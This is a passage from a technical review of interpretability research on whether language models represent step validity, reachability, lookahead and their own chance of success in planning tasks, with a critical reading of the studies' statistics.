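Other experiments confirm that networks can represent whether a step is allowed. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) returns to Othello-GPT, the small network trained on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes on its hidden states separated legal from illegal moves and also sorted the illegal ones into three kinds of rule violation. The probes were most accurate at separating legal moves from illegal ones in general, and least accurate at separating legal moves from one particular kind of violation. Information about the kind of violation would be more useful for repairing a plan than knowing only that a step is not allowed, because it would indicate which precondition had failed.

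Feng and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to find paths through a fixed graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way links. The prompt gives a start and a target, and the network writes the nodes in between. The network isn't given the graph, so it has to learn the links from example paths. To choose the next node, it needs information about which nodes the current node links to and which of those can reach the target. Checking the step it just took requires different information about whether a link leads from the previous node to the current one, so a network can learn to plan without learning to detect when it has taken a step that no link allows.

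To teach it to notice them, the researchers added examples in which a correct partial path ends in a jump between two unlinked nodes, followed by a special "abort" token. They scored the network only on predicting that token, so it never learned to produce the jumps. They then intervened on trained networks after an illegal jump, in cases where the target was still within reach:

| Change to the network or its input | Probability of "abort" |
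|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Block attention to the previous node | 0.008 |
| Replace the previous node with one that makes the jump legal | 0.001 |
| Remove the output of the MLP | 0.000 |

Blocking attention to the current node instead left the probability at 0.997, so general damage did not cause the collapse. Attention brings in the previous node, and the MLP turns the combination of the two nodes into a signal to stop. This is causal evidence of a check on whether a step is valid, though in a tiny network the researchers trained for the purpose.

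The abort signal also carried some information about reachability. When a jump had landed on a dead end, meaning a node with no route to the target, the researchers again replaced the previous node to make the step legal, and the network still gave "abort" a probability of 0.72. The network was never given a separate label for dead ends, but it could have learned them from the abort examples. About 37% of those examples ended at a dead end, and correct paths never contain one. A probe trained on plans labelled "valid" and "invalid" could pick up the same mixture of cues, so a high score would not show whether it had detected legality or reachability.

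The method also works in Qwen3-0.6B, an open pretrained model with 0.6 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on Blocksworld plans with eight or nine blocks and on examples of illegal moves followed by the abort token. The model completed 93% of its plans without aborting, and 94% of those were correct. The researchers compared it with a model trained for as many updates on correct plans only. After they discarded the 7% of that model's plans with the lowest average token probability, 88% of the rest were correct.

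An abort signal for illegal steps does little to prevent plans that end in the wrong place. Feng and colleagues let the network start again whenever it aborted a route through a maze. The share of routes that crossed a wall fell from 22.5% to 13.7%, but the share that ended at the wrong square stayed between 20% and 23%.

### Two abilities on ACPBench-Hard

Huang and colleagues studied open models not specially trained in planning. They used ACPBench-Hard, a successor to the ACPBench test described earlier, which has 130 questions for each of eight tasks across 13 planning domains. Some tasks concern a single action or a given plan, such as listing the actions allowed now, stating what an action changes, or finding the first illegal step in a plan. Others concern everything that could happen, such as naming a fact that can never become true, an action that can never become allowed, or a landmark,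 which is a fact that every successful plan must make true at some point. In the three-block puzzle, "B is clear" is a landmark because no plan can move B until A is off it.

To find out whether one ability could explain the scores, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model, under each way of prompting it, as a person taking an exam. In the version that fitted best, every test taker i has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, every question j has two difficulties, b₁ and b₂, and the chance of a correct answer is

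P(correct) = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂)

where σ converts any number into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If one term is 0.9 and the other 0.1, the chance of success is only 0.09.

Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities, operational reasoning and structural enumeration. The questions that demanded the most operational reasoning were mainly about single steps and given plans, while structural enumeration mattered most for questions about reachability and landmarks. Larger models, and models that wrote out their reasoning, were much better at operational reasoning but hardly any better at structural enumeration. The effect of model size (on a logarithmic scale) was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration.

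The division into exactly two abilities is less certain than this contrast. A version with four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better, and the researchers preferred two partly because two are easier to interpret. Listing every allowed action concerns the present situation, yet it was also fairly hard on the second ability, which may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of finding or completing a list. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, and far larger ones may not show the same plateau.

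The results above concern the models' answers. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Qwen3.5 models to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, and compared each prediction with the model's own judgment of the same answer. On average, the probes were right 66% of the time and the models' judgments 50%. The probes did best on state progression, which involves stating what an action changes.

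| Task | Probe accuracy | Probe right, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State progression | 0.88 | 45.0% |
| Reachability of a fact | 0.71 | 25.2% |
| Landmarks | about 0.58 | 30.2% |
| Reachability of an action | about 0.58 | 29.7% |

Across all tasks, the probe was right and the model's verdict was wrong in 32.0% of cases. Huang and colleagues call these cases externalization failures, a term that suggests the model had the right judgement internally but failed to express it.

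### The arithmetic of the 32%

That share is what we would expect if the probe and the verdict were independent. If a probe is right 66% of the time and the verdict is a coin toss, the probe will be right and the coin wrong in 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases. The reported averages also determine the other combinations. The figures in brackets are for the coin.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
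| Probe right | 34% (33%) | 32% (33%) |
| Probe wrong | 16% (17%) | 18% (17%) |

Every cell is within about one point of the value expected if the probe and the verdict were right or wrong independently of each other. With these accuracies, the share could not have been below 16%, because the probe is right 16 percentage points more often than the verdict. For state progression, the task with the highest share, a probe with an accuracy of 0.88 and a verdict chosen at random would give 44%, close to the reported 45.0%. Averages can hide a relationship within a single model or task, but the 32% alone is not evidence that models suppress a correct judgement.

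The remaining comparison, 66% against 50%, isn't fair either. The researchers trained the probe on labelled examples, so it could learn what wrong answers in this benchmark tend to look like, while the model answered without that training. A model that answers "yes" too readily would also score badly, even if it assigned higher probabilities of "yes" to correct answers than to wrong ones. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to adjust the model's threshold for answering "yes" and to train a text baseline.

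Huang and colleagues also don't report how many of the proposed answers were correct. If two thirds were wrong, a probe that rejected every answer would score about as well as theirs. They don't describe how they split the examples into training and test sets or how they chose the layer. They held out whole tasks for another probe, which predicted how difficult a question was, and doing the same here would have made the validity result more convincing.

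Their separate experiment on question formats gives another reason for caution. In it, models answered the benchmark's questions in yes-or-no form. The comparison below adds the reported gain from this format to the accuracy on open questions.

| Task | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| State progression | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Reachability of a fact | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Landmarks | about 0.58 | 0.77 |
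| Reachability of an action | about 0.58 | 0.63 |

The two columns may come from different questions and different mixes of models, so small differences between them mean little. But in this comparison, the probes have almost no advantage over the models' stated answers for state progression, and the stated answers are clearly better for landmarks. Models of this kind can apparently give much more accurate verdicts than the ones that were right 50% of the time. The low probe score for landmarks may also mean that a weighted sum is the wrong tool, since the models could often answer such questions correctly.

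### Supplying the missing search

Huang and colleagues next tested whether models fail on reachability because they can't search through the possible situations. They gave Qwen3.5-27B a planning program's correct list of reachable facts or actions, but not the answer. In another condition, the model had to write a program to do the search.

| Task | Written reasoning | Model writes the search program | Correct list supplied |
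|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability of a fact | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| Reachability of an action | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| State progression | 76.2% | 13.1% | 74.6% |

The controls for the reachability of facts are good. A list with errors that supported the wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points, while irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. A partial list also lowered accuracy, from 55.4% to 36.9%, perhaps because the model treated everything missing from the list as impossible. Gemma-4-12B, a model from another family, improved by a similar amount with the full list.

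Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. The other rows fit this conclusion less well. The full list didn't help with landmarks, understandably, since knowing that a fact can become true doesn't show that it must. It also hardly helped with the reachability of actions, even though the model should only have needed to find an action missing from the list. Writing a search program gave very poor results on state progression too, so the low scores in that column partly reflect the difficulty of translating a puzzle into code.

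The experiment also tested whether the model already had the right judgement in the supposed externalization failures. If it did, a supplied list should have helped more in cases where the probe had found no correct judgement, which is what the researchers predicted before running the experiment. The list corrected 14.3% of the cases in which both probe and verdict had been wrong and 12.2% of the supposed externalization failures, a difference well within chance. The test may have had too few cases to detect a modest difference, but its result doesn't support calling these cases externalization failures.

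### How far a network can see

Small transformers can compute reachability, at least within limits. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained six-layer networks on graphs described in the prompt and reconstructed the method they had learned. For every node, the network keeps a set of the nodes reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. If one layer has established that node 3 can be reached from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next can add node 5 to the set for node 1, so the distance covered can double with every layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a construction in which each extra layer also doubles the distance the network can check before a move. In the 2024 experiments, however, networks had more trouble learning the task as graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't solve this.

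A network can also store reachability in its weights if it always works on the same graph. *ALPINE* (2024) found that transformers learned which nodes were connected from the paths in their training data, but did not deduce connections that no path had shown. A network that had seen routes from A to B and from B to C would not infer that C can be reached from A. Later results are somewhat more favourable. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found that the weights of networks trained to predict two tokens at a time contained some correct connections that were absent from the training paths. Feng and colleagues found that the weights of their networks partly separated unseen but real connections from impossible ones.

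Neither mechanism transfers easily to a new planning problem. In Blocksworld, each node of the graph is a complete arrangement of the blocks, and the prompt describes only the first arrangement and the goal. Four blocks have 73 arrangements, which a network could learn in training, but ten blocks have about 59 million. To show that a goal is unreachable, a model would need either to check every arrangement reachable from the first one or to find a general reason, such as the fact that two blocks can't each be on top of the other.

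Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, found the same divide when they trained small transformers to decide whether a search should continue or turn back. Their main task was a logic puzzle in which the network chooses values one at a time and a conventional program works out the immediate consequences. Once the program had exposed a contradiction, the network could learn to turn back, but it did so reliably only when the researchers stopped it from attending to its earlier decisions. Without that restriction, its choices in identical situations reached by different routes agreed only 71% of the time. The researchers also tried to teach networks to recognise dead ends before any contradiction had appeared, but this produced no benefit.

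There is good evidence of a decodable signal for step validity, at least in models fine-tuned on plans, but the evidence for reachability in general-purpose models is weak. Partial cues may be enough to produce accuracies of 0.58 to 0.71, without anything like a search. For example, the answer to one question in ACPBench-Hard is that a package can never be unloaded from an airplane at a place without an airport. A probe could get this right by detecting that the place has no airport, without any information about which situations the airplane can reach.

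## Do models look ahead to where a plan leads?

A model that can't search through every possible situation might still look ahead, meaning that it computes something about tokens or actions several steps before it writes them. In the three-block puzzle, "unstack A from B" achieves no part of the goal, but it is a good first step because it lets the hand pick up B two steps later. A model that already represented the later move of B to C could use it to choose this first step. Many studies report lookahead, but some show only that a probe can predict later text, which can happen without any planning.

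### Two explanations for information about later tokens

Training can lead a model to prepare for later tokens, even though it scores each next-token prediction separately. Later tokens draw on the hidden states of earlier ones through attention, so when training adjusts the computation at one token, it reduces the error both there and at later tokens that use the result. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways in which hidden states could come to contain information about the future. In pre-caching, the model computes something that later tokens will need, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In the breadcrumbs account, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

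To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks, in which errors at later tokens can't influence how the network computes earlier hidden states. They first tried an artificial task in which storing results early should help. The network reads a random number x at each position and usually has to output that number. At some positions, chosen at random, it must instead output a sum over the ten previous numbers:

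yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. When 30% of positions required the sum, an ordinary network had an error of 0.003. A myopic network, whose training ignored how the computation at each position affects later predictions, had an error of 1.03, close to the 1.26 from always outputting zero. On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 lost little from myopic training. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features that help with the current prediction also help with later ones. Pre-caching, or computing features specifically for later predictions, mattered more in larger models, including one with 2.8 billion parameters.

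Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether pre-caching explains why later tokens are decodable in Gemma 2 2B. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They removed each feature at a token i and measured the change d in the model's prediction of each later token. The ratio

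Q = (dᵢ₊₂ + dᵢ₊₃ + …) / dᵢ₊₁

is high for features that mainly affect later predictions and low for features that mainly affect the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead, and checked which features pointed in the directions that these maps relied on.

The maps' reliance on a feature correlated negatively with its Q at every distance. If pre-caching made later tokens decodable, the maps should have relied most on features with a high Q. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, which is that a probe can predict the next few words of ordinary text largely because neighbouring predictions need similar information.

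The result doesn't rule out pre-caching in general. The test covers only a few tokens, about the length of one Blocksworld action. A pre-cached feature could also help later without identifying a particular word, for example by recording that a bracket in a computer program is still open. Features related to code and formal structure were especially common at both extremes of Q. When the researchers trained small networks on children's stories, the myopic ones had a much higher error (3.29 against 2.53), so pre-caching helped there.

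They also identify a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature at positions where the feature has no use because it is useful at others. In their Othello experiments, probes recovered both the squares that affect the next legal moves and the squares that don't better than chance, but they did better on the squares that do. A fact that matters only at the tenth step of a plan may likewise be represented at the first step, but less reliably.

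### Predicting an answer before the model writes it

Exact words are hard to decode far in advance. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three large open models continue passages of general text and trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than a predictor based only on how common each token was.

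Broader properties of an answer are easier to predict. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) probed eight models with seven or eight billion parameters just before they wrote their first token. Two-layer probes predicted the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after reasoning about a question. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85, and 0.64 when the probe was tested on a different collection of prompts.

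Much of this may come from the request itself. A prompt that asks for an essay will get a longer answer than one that asks for a date, and a hard arithmetic problem needs more steps than an easy one. Dong and colleagues compare their classification probes with random guessing, but only a baseline that predicts from the text alone would show how much the hidden states add.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether models use such information. They repeated the story experiment, giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second that introduced an animal. Their probe predicted the animal about as well as the original probe had in Llama-3-8B. They then replaced the hidden states at the prompt's last token, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to that animal in less than 10% of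 cases, and the original animal usually appeared anyway. The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so it may hold a plan at several tokens, but the decodable information at the last token usually did not determine the animal.

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to recover the whole upcoming paragraph from the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at a paragraph break. They first copied the states into a run of the same model with a blank prompt and let it continue. They also trained a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the upcoming paragraph, which a separate model turned back into text. They compared the results with what the model wrote when it saw only the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

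| How the researchers produced the text | Similarity to the real next paragraph |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map from hidden states | 0.55 |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break therefore held about as much information as five tokens of the paragraph. The method recovered subjects better than details and did worse on outlines of whole answers. In a related test on Gemma-2-9B, the next paragraph's topic hardly showed up before the break (similarity 0.12) but was clearer at the break (0.48). If plans work the same way, we might be able to decode the next stage of a plan long before we could decode how the plan ends.

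### Lookahead in planning problems

*Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, looked for representations of future actions in models solving Blocksworld puzzles. The researchers fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on puzzles with up to six coloured blocks, then trained probes to predict which colour each later step would name. At the first step of a six-step plan, a linear probe on Llama 2 predicted the colour in the sixth step with an accuracy of 0.51. Guessing among six equally common colours would give about 0.17. Accuracy improved as the step came closer.

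But the prompt states the goal, and the last block to be moved has to end up where the goal requires. A probe could therefore beat guessing by picking a colour from the goal, even if the model hadn't worked out the steps in between. When the researchers analysed attention, they found that the model relied mainly on the goal and the most recent steps. They also report maximum accuracies, presumably across layers, from tests on only 80 plans, so 0.51 is probably somewhat too high.

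Men and colleagues added a causal test. They blocked attention to the colours named in all earlier steps, then unblocked one step at a time. In the other model, Vicuna, unblocking step two alone raised the probability of the correct sixth decision by 0.24. This shows that the sixth decision draws on the record of step two, but not that the model was preparing for the sixth decision when it wrote step two. Even a greedy planner, which plans one step at a time, has to use the record of which blocks it has already moved, so the result doesn't justify their conclusion that the model isn't a greedy planner.

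Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided training probes to predict the future and measured mutual information instead. This is how much knowing one variable A reduces uncertainty about another variable B:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

It is zero when A and B are independent. The researchers couldn't estimate it directly because hidden states contain too many numbers, so they trained another network to compress large groups of them into a small set of codes, then counted how often codes occurred together. They compared a code for all the prompt's hidden states below the last layer with a code for the hidden state that determines each later token.

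The results varied by task. In small models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. Other models learned to find paths through random graphs from links listed in the prompt. On short paths, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal. On longer paths, information about later nodes also stayed relatively high.

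They then tested whether the models kept track of alternatives. Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with either. The researchers measured how much information the hidden states held about the correct path the model did not write, and divided it by the information they held about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states distinguish an unused solution from a path that doesn't work.

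| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

This comes closer to representing feasibility than predicting the model's own words does, since the model never writes the alternative path. But a local cue could explain part of the result. The prompt lists the last intermediate node of each correct path right next to the goal, and presumably doesn't do so for any decoy node. That cue would help most on short paths, which have only two intermediate nodes, and the ratio is much higher there.

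### Planning a rhyme

Stronger evidence of lookahead comes from changing a model's hidden states and watching what it writes later. Rhyming couplets suit this approach because the first line determines the sound that should end the second, while the words in between can vary.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the earlier words as well as the rhyme. They could also make the line end with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a feature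 for it. The demonstration is persuasive, but it rests on a few examples from one closed model, which outside researchers can't examine in the same way.

Hanna and Ameisen turned this kind of evidence into a strict definition in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which they later expanded into their 2026 paper. A model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

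- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and already represents "Austin" when it processes "Texas". This could be forward planning, but it is backward planning only if the representation also causes the model to output "is", which is the natural next word anyway.

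The study tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where a model had wrongly chosen "a". Boosting random features had no such effect. These results meet both conditions, although the planned noun is only one word beyond the word the model is about to write.

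With couplets, the same models met only the first condition. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word of the altered second line and had the model complete it while they kept steering towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme no more often than when it completed the original second line under the same steering, so the earlier words in the altered line apparently did not lead up to the new rhyme.

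Maar, Paperno and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *What's the Plan?* (2026), which is unrelated to the 2024 paper of the same name. They steered 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, towards different rhymes. To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line led towards the rhyme to some extent. The two conclusions may differ because the studies used different standards. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering during their test, which could hide a small contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues counted any increase above chance.

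Steering at the newline gives stronger evidence of planning than steering at the last word of the first line. Changing the hidden state at that last word may simply make the model treat it as a different word. This would also affect a model that doesn't plan and looks back for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. The newline avoids this problem because it has no sound of its own. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

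Ma and Rui studied this difference in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the newline than from the tokens after it. In Gemma-3, the gap in probe accuracy between the newline and the first word of the new line grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Judging by the probes alone, all three families seem to plan at the newline.

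The researchers then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in their rhyme word, such as "doom" and "dread". They swapped hidden states at one token across all layers and counted how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word.

| Model | States swapped at the last word | States swapped at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
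| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the 13 models other than Gemma-3-27B, the newline figure never exceeded 7%. These models apparently kept using the rhyme word itself, even where the newline contained information about the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, single-layer swaps showed that the influence shifted from the last word to the newline at around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, accounted for about 90% of the newline effect, while randomly chosen heads accounted for none of it.

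The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Ma and Rui also point out that inserted states might influence the model in ways its own states normally don't. But the contrast between models is very large, and a steering experiment with far more prompts showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family. A feasibility probe could similarly mislead by detecting information that the model never uses.

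Computer code is closer to a practical plan, because one wrong token can make a program fail. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) applied causal criteria similar to Hanna and Ameisen's to Gemma-2-2B. The model ended its line of the carrot couplet with "habit", but the features for that word affected its output only at the last moment, so it had improvised. On programming problems, it sometimes planned. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1. A feature for that "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that leads to the sorting instruction. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The model switched between planning and improvising even within a single program, so evidence that it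 looks ahead at one token doesn't show that it does so at the next.

### Foreseeing a plan and judging it

A model's hidden states may encode the later steps of a bad plan as clearly as those of a good one. Suppose the model is about to write "pick up B, stack B on C" while A is still on top of B. If its hidden states at the first step already encode "stack B on C", a lookahead probe can predict the second step even though the first is illegal. A model could also represent that "pick up B" is illegal without representing anything about what it will write next.

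This difference is hard to see in rhyming because the model controls whether it reaches its goal. Once it has settled on "rabbit", it is free to write the word. In Blocksworld, whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal depends on the rules and the starting situation, not on how firmly the model has settled on it.

Game-playing networks are a useful comparison because their training depends on whether their moves succeed. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of learned lookahead inside a chess network, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) studied planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out, so a network that foresees its moves without evaluating them will fail. Training on text puts much less pressure on a model to evaluate the steps it foresees, since the text includes plans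 that don't work.

None of the lookahead experiments on planning problems compared plans that succeed with plans that fail. Men and colleagues analysed 400 correct plans and left out the failures, even though their models failed on nearly 40% of the hardest puzzles. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured alternative paths only for problems that the model had solved. In both of their path-finding tasks, the more accurate model also had more information about the alternative path relative to its information about the decoy, but two models per task are too few to establish a connection.

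The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers could train Men and colleagues' probes on one set of plans, then test them on new successful and failed plans of the same length. If the probes predicted later steps less accurately in the failed plans, bad plans might result from the model choosing each step as it goes. If the probes were equally accurate in both, the model would be representing later steps in advance even when those steps can't work.

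Some indirect evidence suggests that lookahead is weaker before a failure. When the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly chose "a" over "an", far fewer features for the planned noun were active than when they chose correctly. The 14-billion-parameter model had many such features active in both cases. Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning did worse than the tuned version on programming tasks that involved planning, but not on those that the tuned version solved by improvising. Failure here means a grammatical slip or a faulty program, and a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" has not judged that its sentence will go wrong.

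Among these researchers, only Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict success directly. Before a model had written anything, their probes predicted better than chance whether it would answer a difficult multiple-choice question correctly. This requires no lookahead, because a question can be recognizably hard before the model has begun to work out an answer. The result is evidence about the model's chance of success, which could be decodable even if the steps of its plan are not.

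## Do models represent their own chance of success?

Like Dong and colleagues, several groups have trained probes to predict whether a model will succeed. They have tested these probes on factual questions, mathematics, code and AI agent runs, and some have tracked the prediction as the model wrote its solution.

### Success rate and solvability

Models usually choose each next token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define the expected success rate s(π, q) as the probability that a single attempt by model π at problem q gives the right answer. They estimate it from K separate attempts:

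ŝ = number of correct attempts / K

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three Blocksworld puzzles.

| Goal | Solvable | Correct plans | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on C, with three blocks | Yes | 6 of 10 | 0.6 |
| An arrangement of twenty blocks, forty steps away | Yes | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| A on B and B on A | No | 0 of 10 | 0 |

The model's estimated chance of success is the same for the twenty-block puzzle as for the impossible one, although a stronger model might solve the twenty-block puzzle every time. The estimate is also rough, because a model that solves a puzzle in 5% of attempts still has about a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

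How researchers count success also matters. If each attempt independently has a 0.3 probability of success, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Lugoloobi and colleagues use this generous count for code. For mathematics, they mostly check the most common answer among five attempts.

### Predicting success before the first token

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on hidden states at the tokens between the end of the question and the start of the answer. They used open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-OSS-20B, which lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort.

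One of their collections contains about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, the AMC, with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one probe to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model solves each problem. They compared both probes with predictors that used only the problem's length or only its words, weighted by how distinctive each word is. The scores are rank correlations.

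| Model | What is predicted | From hidden states | From words | From length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human difficulty | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's success rate | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Human difficulty | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | Model's success rate | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | Human difficulty | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
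| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | Model's success rate | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | Human difficulty | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | Model's success rate | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Across models, the correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's own success rate. Noisy labels explain part of this gap for GPT-OSS-20B, because the researchers estimated its success rates from only five attempts per problem. But the gap was still large for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem. The hidden states therefore carry clearer information about how hard a problem is for students than about how often the model will solve it.

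The probes predicted better than the words alone in every comparison, though the words were a strong predictor of human difficulty. The margin was smaller on programming problems, where the probes reached AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models, compared with about 0.85 for the words.

### Why more reasoning may hide the outcome

As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased from low to high, its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. The probe's average AUROC for predicting the model's success in mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64, and the word baseline's fell from 0.68 to 0.58.

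| Test set | Problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K, school word problems | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of the three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC, not in the average | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At high effort, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the 0.375 depends on where the probe ranked the two failures. There was no decline on MATH. The AMC results are better evidence that success becomes harder to predict, since they cover nearly 3,000 problems.

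Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that adding a layer to the probe recovers much of the loss at high effort, raising the average from 0.64 to 0.76. This improvement also depends on the two AIME failures. The larger probe did worse than the linear one on MATH and GSM8K, and its correlation with the success rate on AMC was only 0.11.

There are good reasons to expect some decline. Before the first token, the model has processed only the question. If it then writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, the outcome depends on which method it happens to try and whether it corrects its mistakes.

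A probe's AUROC can also fall without any loss of information. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A probe that perfectly separated the easy problems from the hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.85. If longer reasoning raised the success rates to 97% and 85%, the same probe's AUROC would be only 0.68, because many of the remaining failures would be due to chance.

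The researchers' explanation is based on the length of the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that humans find hard, including ones it could reliably solve, and this tendency grew with reasoning effort. Longer answers still failed more often, though. The finding shows that a model may work longer on a problem without being more likely to fail, but it doesn't explain why the hidden states before the answer would predict success less well.

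### Choosing a model with the probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues used the predictions to decide which of five options should answer each question: GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels or one of two smaller models. For each option i, they took the predicted probability of success p̂ᵢ and the usual cost ĉᵢ, and chose the option with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ − λĉᵢ

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort while costing about 70% less.

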